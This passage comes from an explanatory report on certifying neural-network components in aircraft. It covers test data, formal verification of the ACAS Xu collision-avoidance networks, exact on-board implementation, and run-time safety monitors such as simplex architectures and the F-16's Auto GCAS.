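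Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is harmless for setting requirements, because engineers must later verify the component on realistic, correlated images, and he keeps the target of 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> for the whole component as a second requirement. The second requirement is essential because the faded-sign network would pass the first. To verify it directly, engineers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed alert. That would take a lot of taxiing but is feasible for an advisory system, whereas a target of 10<sup>-9</sup> would require three billion encounters.

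### Whether the test data match real use

Every figure above also depends on representative test data, in which conditions occur about as often as they will in service. A larger sample does not help if the data are unrepresentative.

Suppose the runway finder misses 1% of runways in clear air and 20% in haze. If 5% of the test images are hazy, the measured miss rate is about 2%. At an airport with haze on 40% of approaches, the same network will miss 8.6% of runways. The test was correct, but the mix of conditions has changed. This is the mildest form of distribution shift. In a worse form, the aircraft meets something that the test data never contained, and the measured rate cannot be used to predict how the network will perform.

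Engineers can deal with the mild form by reporting results separately for each condition, as the FAA's runway alignment study does for times of day. An operator that knows how often its airports are hazy can then work out its own miss rate. Separate reporting multiplies the data needed, because each condition needs a sample large enough for its own estimate.

Engineers can look for missing conditions by dividing the operational design domain into boxes and counting how many contain data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten ranges, which gives 1,000 boxes, and had images in about 700. Most of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as close to the runway and at a large angle to it. They also found too few images in bad weather, no images of runways wider than 50 metres, and a need for desert backgrounds. The percentage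 of boxes filled means little by itself because it depends on their size, and a single box covering the whole domain would always give 100%. Even full coverage would not make the data representative, because one hazy image is enough to fill a box that should hold thousands.

A stricter check is to keep whole groups of data out of training, such as an airport, a season or a type of camera, and see how much the error grows on them. Daedalean did this when it compared familiar and new runways, and it found a weakness that a test on randomly chosen images would have hidden. Engineers can also look at which parts of an image the network uses. When the researchers blurred small areas, the outline network's output depended mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. This makes it less likely that the network was relying on a building beside a familiar runway, but it cannot show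 that the network will work at a new runway.

EASA's guidance calls for representative data and generalisation guarantees but does not settle how to demonstrate them. EASA therefore managed a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find concrete means of compliance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding. They surveyed existing methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness, tried the promising ones on toy problems, and then applied them to complex aviation cases. According to EASA, the result is a general development procedure with recommendations for applying the W-shaped life cycle. Such a procedure makes it easier for a regulator to compare applicants' evidence, but applicants who follow it still have to know what conditions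 the aircraft will meet.

That knowledge is always incomplete. Nobody at Daedalean would have had a reason to list rivers with two bridges before the flight. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs in flight can catch some of the cases that developers didn't foresee. The manufacturer can also compare images recorded in service with the test data. If the two differ, it can label a new sample and measure the error rate again.

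## Mathematical proof about the network and its implementation

Formal verification, unlike testing, aims to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. Engineers specify exactly what the network must do for those inputs, and a program called a solver either finds an input that breaks this requirement or proves that there is none. The proof covers the trained network as a mathematical formula, so engineers must also show that the code on the aircraft computes the same formula.

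### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research uses the same small networks, made for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. The system's designers worked out the best advice in advance for a grid of possible encounters. The resulting table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

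*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the design, which uses 45 networks. Each network has five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden units in six layers, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

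Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any value between the simulated ones, and it could give wrong advice for some of those values.

### How a solver proves a property

Networks are hard for a solver to check because each hidden unit replaces a negative sum with zero. Fixing which sums are negative reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Solvers do this by splitting the problem into cases.

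Katz and colleagues use a tiny network as an example, with one input x and two hidden units:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −x)

output = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

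The solver therefore splits on the first unit. If x is zero or more, the first unit equals x and the second is zero, so the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and the second equals −x, so the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains an exception, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

Here, splitting on one unit also settled the other. This effect makes the method practical, because a network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, too many for any computer to check. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by allowing units' values to violate the max rule temporarily while it adjusts them. It splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair its values.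 On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

No such trick is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed exception, but no known method always finds one quickly. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single hidden unit can represent each condition:

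1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every condition. Network inputs can also be fractions, so the full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

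### What solvers proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
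| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six versions) | 1 for each | Four proved, one false, one without an answer in time |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing time in total. One of the exceptions was a real fault, in which a network's advice for an input differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

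The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable, which means the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, reported that 34 of the 45 networks violate the property and asked how much of the input range is affected. A solver stops at the first violation, so it returns the same result for a network with one bad input as for a network with millions. Counting the bad inputs is harder than finding one, and an exact count was still unfinished after 24 hours. The researchers therefore wrote a program that repeatedly divides the input range, keeps one part at random, counts the bad inputs in the small piece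 that remains and scales the result up. For one network it found, with at least 99% confidence, that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the range violates the property. This share gives every input equal weight, so it would equal the failure rate in flight only if all encounters were equally likely.

Newer solvers are much faster. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the common approach, which encloses each unit between straight lines, calculates limits on the output, and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. Even a fast solver can make rounding errors. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee its verdicts.

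### From one advisory to a whole flight

All these properties concern a single advisory. An encounter involves dozens in a row, and each turn changes the inputs to the next advisory. To prove that the aircraft will not collide, engineers have to analyse the networks together with the movement of both aircraft, which researchers call closed-loop verification.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means that the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

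They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Then they worked backwards from every possible collision. For each one they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained, or until they reached one where the intruder was beyond the system's range of ten nautical miles. In the latter case, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

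The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle representing the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

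Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 collisions. The unmanned aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in those collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

The study doesn't show that compressing the table caused the collisions. The method used to make such tables balances collision risk against unnecessary alerts, so following a table's advice can also lead to rare collisions. But the results show how little the earlier proofs guaranteed, because a network that never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead can still advise a turn too late to prevent a collision.

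### Closed-loop proofs and repairs

Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower case, in which the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounded inputs, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft so that the proof covers the system in use.

Bak and Tran's analysis also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At these speeds the aircraft covers at least 1,000 feet between checks, the full width of the collision zone, so it could pass through the zone unnoticed. Bak and Tran say they could close this gap by enlarging the sets of positions they analyse. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a method that follows the aircraft continuously between advisories.

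An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), worked forwards on two simplified systems, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. It divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a solver to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. It then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and continued until no new cells appeared. For the turning system, this took 14.8 billion solver queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

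They proved both systems safe under ideal conditions and then relaxed the conditions until the proof failed:

| System | Relaxed condition | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb and descent | Acceleration up to 5 ft/s² above or below the assumed value | Safe | None needed |
| Climb and descent | Pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | Not proved, because the advice keeps reversing | Safe after blocking a second reversal |
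| Turns | Turn rates slightly above or below the assumed values | Not proved | Safe up to 0.2 degrees per second after retraining |
| Turns | Position errors of up to 5% | Not proved, because the advice can keep reversing | Suggested but not tested |
| Turns | Both aircraft equally fast | Not proved | None |

A failed proof does not mean that a collision is possible, because the method treats a whole cell as reachable if the aircraft can reach any part of it. The failures were still useful. A simple rule was enough to fix the fault with the late pilot, and the analysis then confirmed that the rule worked. A drawback of the retraining is that the new networks give more alerts.

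*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents a way to prove safety without following the aircraft step by step. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that move continuously under the control of a program. Engineers first use it to prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe for all time. They then use a solver to check whether the network ever outputs an action outside the envelope.

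Take a drone that taxis towards a barrier at distance d. It is moving at speed v, can accelerate at a rate a, can brake at a rate b, and makes a new decision every T seconds. It may accelerate only if it could still stop afterwards:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the drone covers while accelerating, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed. Once engineers have proved this rule safe, the solver only has to look for a speed and distance at which the network accelerates the drone even though the rule forbids it. If there is none, the drone never hits the barrier, however long it operates. The guarantee still depends on the brakes working as well as the formula assumes.

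### Images without a specification

Every proof so far begins with inputs that have a physical meaning, such as a distance or a speed. The input to a runway finder is a grid of pixels, and nobody can formally define which grids show a runway. Engineers therefore cannot prove that "the network finds every runway", because they cannot state that property formally.

Engineers can specify a small neighbourhood around an image with a known answer and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. This property, called local robustness, rules out sudden errors near the test images, but it guarantees nothing about a runway that looks different from all of them. It also doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a network that gave the same answer for every image would be perfectly robust.

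The size of the network is another obstacle to proof. One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and the network in Daedalean's landing study has about 2.25 million. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. However, a faster solver would not provide the missing specification.

Researchers have tried to solve this problem by replacing the camera with a second network that generates the image for any given position. Solvers can then analyse the image generator, the controller and the vehicle's movement as one system whose inputs are physical quantities again. Akinwande and colleagues built a generator whose only inputs besides position are a few physical conditions, such as lighting, so readers can tell which conditions a proof covers. They tested the approach on an emergency braking system. Using an older generator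 of greyscale images, they classified every starting state as safe or unsafe, whereas the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. Using their own generator of colour images, they classified more than 80% of starting states, the first published result for that version. They also built a generator for aircraft taxiing, but measured only how realistic its images were.

The researchers point out that the guarantee holds for the real vehicle only as far as the generated images are faithful. A proof about generated images of dry taxiways would not cover a wet taxiway with reflections. The specification problem has moved from the network to the image generator, and engineers still need test data to show that the generator is realistic.

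For some objects, geometry can take the place of examples. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) consider flat objects of known shape, including runway markings and traffic signs. From the shape and the camera's properties, they calculate exactly which pixels the object should fill from any position. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and derive a guaranteed limit on its error. The guarantee requires that the whole object is in view and that the real black-and-white image differs from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. Worn paint, snow or a shadow across the markings could break the second condition, but engineers can check it, unlike a vague condition such as "looks like a runway".

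### From the trained model to the aircraft's code

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but an aircraft computer rounds after almost every step. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the system selects. Test results from the computer that trained the network may not hold on the aircraft computer for the same reason.

Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have worked through this problem with a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so crews add up cautious estimates for the fuel, passengers and cargo. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and help engineers decide when to replace worn parts.

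The order in which a program adds numbers can affect the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra binary digit. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A network adds thousands of numbers, and two programs that both implement its formula correctly can add them in different orders.

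A precise description of the network must therefore include more than the formula. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define four levels of detail:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical operations, on exact numbers |
| 1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it |
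| 2 | The order of all additions and multiplications, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials |
| 3 | The processor instructions and the rounding of each result |

Engineers often move networks between programs in a file format called ONNX. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX only roughly reaches level 0, because its definitions of some operations lack important details. It also doesn't define what happens when a result exceeds the range of the number format. For example, the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, and a programmer can't tell from the file what 127 + 1 should give. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems.

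An exact match at level 3 is expensive, so the 2025 study allows small differences and calculates how large they may be. For any input,

error on the aircraft ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two versions

The trained model's largest error was 0.55 on the scale of its output, and the limit was 1.0, so the implemented code could differ from the model by about 0.45. Other requirements were stricter, and the strictest allowed a difference of only 0.008. The 32-bit code on an aircraft processor differed by less than a millionth and passed easily. Versions with 16-bit and 14-bit integers also passed, but those with 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed.

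The researchers measured these differences on 4,288 test samples, so a larger difference could occur on another input. They describe a proof that covers all inputs as future work.

A second study, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), required the code's outputs to match the trained model's exactly. It used a different network for the same task and assumed level C. The network reads 14 flight measurements at 25 moments half a second apart, and its average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. The engineers built the code in nine ways, for two processors and several compilers and number formats, and eight of the nine versions matched the trained model exactly on the test data. The ninth differed because it used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds in one step,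 and so rounds once instead of twice. Its outputs matched after the engineers switched that instruction off.

The engineers also used formal proof to show that no intermediate result could exceed the range of its number format, for any permitted input. They used the quick method from the two-unit example, which calculates the range of each unit separately. Its limits are often too loose to prove that a network gives good answers, but they are tight enough to rule out overflow, and the absence of overflow is easy to specify. To keep the ranges small, the engineers had changed the network so that its internal functions cut off every value below 0 or above 1. This can reduce accuracy, in which case the network needs more training.

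They also stored the weights in a data file separate from the code and limited the size of the weights that the code must handle. A retrained network within that limit can use the same code and the same evidence that the code is correct. Its accuracy needs new evidence because accuracy depends on the new weights.

### Execution time

The weight estimator has to finish within one millisecond, because a correct answer can still arrive too late. The running time of a neural network is easier to analyse than that of much conventional software, because the network performs the same number of operations whatever the input. Valot and colleagues timed the estimator on both processors and concluded that speed was not a concern for such a small network.

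However, the program can take longer than the measured time, because data may arrive late from memory and programs on other processor cores may compete for the same memory. Certification requires an upper limit that includes such delays, and the researchers left that calculation to a full development project.

Vision networks need far more computing power, often from a special chip called an accelerator. Engineers depend on a compiler to translate the network into the chip's instructions. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, studied an open-source accelerator similar to one that Daedalean uses. The accelerator's standard compiler rearranges a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. The researchers, from Airbus and ONERA, wrote a simpler compiler that saves the result of every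 step for inspection and plans the work in advance, which makes the execution time more predictable. So far they have used it to run LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on simulators of the chip.

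## Run-time monitors and protective architectures

A perfectly implemented network still makes the mistakes it learned in training. Engineers can tolerate some of these mistakes if another part of the system prevents harm. In run-time assurance, conventional software monitors the aircraft while the learned component is in control, and takes over before a mistake becomes dangerous. The safety case then rests mainly on that conventional software, which engineers can develop under DO-178C as usual.

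### The simplex design

In the basic arrangement, which engineers call simplex, a complex controller such as a neural network normally flies the aircraft. A simple backup performs less well but can keep the aircraft safe. A monitor checks for approaching danger, and a switch hands control to the backup when the monitor's rule is met. Redman and colleagues recommend that the monitor and backup have their own sensors, power and computers, so that a fault in the complex controller cannot disable them. The monitor and backup also need a development assurance level that matches the danger, even if the controller's level is lower.

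The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to recover. Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay at least 30 metres above the ground, and the backup is a steep climb. The system needs one second to detect the danger and start the climb, which then accelerates the drone upwards at 10 m/s². A drone descending at v m/s loses v metres during that second and another v²/20 metres before it stops descending.

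| Descent speed | Height lost before the climb starts | Height lost during the recovery | Height at which to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 70 m |
| 40 m/s | 40 m | 80 m | 150 m |

It is better for the monitor to calculate its switching height from the drone's current descent speed than to use a fixed height. If it waited until the 30-metre limit to switch, a drone descending at 20 m/s would hit the ground. A fixed height of 150 metres would be safe at all three speeds, but would stop the drone from flying low when descending slowly.

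### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Auto GCAS contains no learned component, and the pilot is the complex controller it guards against. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

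According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a profile of the highest terrain ahead. When the recovery path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a tight turn. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds before the collision-avoidance system pulled it out. It also lists the system's requirements in order of priority, which are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. So the Air Force ranks avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes. Pilots can override the system, and they would have a reason to if it kept interrupting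 low-level flying.

The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The zero-failure rule implies a failure rate below about 0.2% per recovery, if the tests were independent and representative.

Counts of the crashes Auto GCAS has prevented differ. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reported that the system had saved 11 F-16s and 15 people. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center classed three incidents from 2016, 2020 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. These counts are evidence that the system saves lives, but they omit crashes it failed to prevent, so they don't measure how often it works when needed.

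The simplex design suits ground collision avoidance unusually well because the terrain is mapped, one manoeuvre avoids it in most cases, and conventional software can calculate the last safe moment to start that manoeuvre. This works the same way whoever or whatever is flying, so the same monitor could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. The Air Force also places protective limits on the learned pilots it tests on the X-62A, a modified F-16.

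### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, turns the simplex design into requirements. The standards body wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says that parts may apply to crewed ones. It calls any part without accepted assurance evidence a complex function, and surrounds it with four parts that do have such evidence:

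- An input manager checks sensor data before the other parts use them, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees.
- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- One or more recovery functions provide a safe alternative.
- A switch passes on exactly one output at a time.

The standard separates the limits that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the drone example, the limit is 30 metres and the threshold is the height in the last column. Designers have to account for every delay, including the time to choose and start a recovery function. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

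A simplex system protects the aircraft only where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM writes this as an intersection of two sets:

coverage = (situations some monitor can detect) ∩ (situations some recovery function can handle)

Suppose a drone's monitor needs satellite navigation, and the drone's only recovery function is to land immediately. The system then has no coverage under a bridge, where the monitor may lose the satellite signal, or over a crowd, where landing is dangerous. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage.

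Manufacturers can update the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, because the evidence concerns the parts around it. This could help an army that has to retrain a network every few weeks, provided the monitor covers every dangerous mistake the new version could make.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report, assessed run-time assurance and contingency management, which is planning what a system does when something goes wrong. It found that engineers need better ways to handle the uncertainty in learned models, and that safety-critical use will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommended new AI-specific standards, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The report was published in June 2026, but the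 project ended in September 2024, so its findings predate the two 2026 studies described below.

### How much protection a monitor adds

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor catches 99% of these errors in time for a backup that always works. The remaining rate is

10<sup>-3</sup> × (1 − 0.99) = 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour

This would meet the target for a major failure, which the network alone misses by a factor of 100. But someone has to show that the monitor catches 99% of dangerous errors. By the zero-failure rule, it would have to catch about 300 of them without missing any. At one error per 1,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 300,000 hours, the same time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour for the whole system directly.

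The monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers can get evidence about it in another way. They can deliberately create the danger it guards against, as the F-16's testers did 1,670 times, or prove mathematically that its rule is correct. Both are much easier when the monitor checks something simple, such as height above terrain.

A second network is a less reliable safeguard. Counting each hour as one trial, two networks that each make an error once in 1,000 hours would be wrong together at a rate of only 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour if their errors were independent. As with the Runway Sign Classifier's pair, engineers cannot assume that they are. If a tenth of each network's errors have a cause that affects both, such as glare on the camera, the result is

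0.1 × 10<sup>-3</sup> + (0.9 × 10<sup>-3</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour

The shared errors make the pair 100 times worse than it would be if the networks' errors were independent. A third network would not help when glare causes all three to fail. Redman and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to ensure that learned components are independent enough for voting to work. A monitor that uses different sensors and a different method is more likely to be right when the network is wrong.

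### Boeing's taxiing problem

Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked on such monitors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes their work on a problem set by Boeing. A neural network estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance:

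| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional image processing | When satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² puts the position estimate 18 metres off after a minute. Snow on the centreline could mislead both the vision monitor and the network.

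Conventional software then chooses one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop on the runway every time they disagree. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects monitors and commands, along with a proof that the software matches the specifications.

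To provoke errors, the team trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure or false-alarm rates. A badly trained network may also fail differently from a good one, but that matters less here than it would for many monitors, because these check the aircraft's position regardless of why the network steered wrongly.

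The programme later moved to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether the network's plan and a conventional planner's plan keep them apart, and selects one of the two. Unlike avoiding the ground, this requires assumptions about what the other aircraft will do. The demonstrations included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. NASA has also flown small drones with a monitor that runs separately from the autopilot and estimates risk during flight. That monitor can start an emergency action itself or leave the decision to the pilot (Ancel, 2024).

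### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Position monitors work only if another sensor can measure what the network estimates. Otherwise, engineers can check whether the network's input resembles its training data. The taxiing system included a detector for this check, and its output helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after slowing or stopping.

The training flights for the landing-gear network that ignored the flaps never included an aircraft above 500 feet with the gear up and the flaps set. Such a detector would flag this case as new if it checked combinations of inputs, but not if it checked each input separately, because each value had occurred many times. Once the case was flagged, the system could fall back on another warning.

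Nearly every image is a new combination of pixels, so the detector needs a measure of similarity. One method on Cofer's list, SCOD, looks for weights that could change without affecting the network's outputs on the training data. If changing those weights would alter the output for a new input, the training data did little to determine that output, and the detector flags the input as unfamiliar.

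An input's unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to whether the network will misread it. A network may handle a new runway perfectly and then misread a shadow on one it was trained on. Engineers therefore have to measure how many of the network's actual errors the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar images it flags.

### Monitoring a landing network's internal features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of a network that finds the four corners of a runway, with a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers built a dictionary of 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, so that a combination of eight patterns approximately reproduces the numbers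 for any patch.

They then classed each pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in all four image sources, and as style otherwise. The sources were two simulators and two satellite services, which show runways in different visual styles. The content patterns that the researchers inspected responded to runway markings, edges and the horizon. About 82% of the network's reliance was on content. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80% although its average error was much larger, so a high score does not show that a network is accurate.

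The monitor treats the image as unusable unless it detects enough of the right patterns. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it rated a randomly chosen usable image higher than a randomly chosen unusable one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The unusable images were an easy test, however, because the researchers made them by cropping ordinary pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can detect missing corners, but not that it detects when the network misplaces visible ones, which is the more dangerous error for a pilot following the display.

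### Safety Nets

For some functions, engineers can find all of a network's errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, one that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents. They trained networks to imitate the original table of advice, compared the two at every point in the table, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point in the table and uses the stored correction for that point if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network.

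| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs more corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation without any statistics.

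The guarantee covers only the table's points. Between them, the outcome depends on rounding, and bearings in the turning system are about 9 degrees apart if the points are evenly spaced. An earlier version of the design used solvers to prove agreement across whole regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The table's own advice can also lead to rare collisions, so agreement with the table does not rule them out.

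The space savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, but their turning system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and their climbing system covers a limited range of vertical speeds. A plain list of the correct advice, with one byte per point, would need only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. At this scale, the list does the same job in less space and without a network. More compact storage could shrink the second Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. The method may also save space for the full systems, which have up to 10,000 times as many points, but nobody has yet shown this.

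The method also requires engineers to have a correct answer for every possible input. They have these answers for collision advice and could have them for the cruise-altitude function, but not for camera images.

### Where protection fails

False alarms are the most common drawback of a monitor. Suppose the monitor for the network that errs once in 1,000 hours raises a false alarm every ten hours. In 1,000 hours, the backup takes over about 100 times unnecessarily and once for a real error. Each takeover may carry its own risk, such as a sudden climb in busy airspace. If one in 10,000 takeovers causes an accident, false alarms add 10<sup>-5</sup> accidents per hour, the same rate as the errors that the monitor misses in the earlier calculation. Setting the monitor to act later reduces false alarms but leaves less time to recover. Several monitors can also trigger conflicting actions at once,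 so Redman and colleagues call for analysis of how monitors interact.

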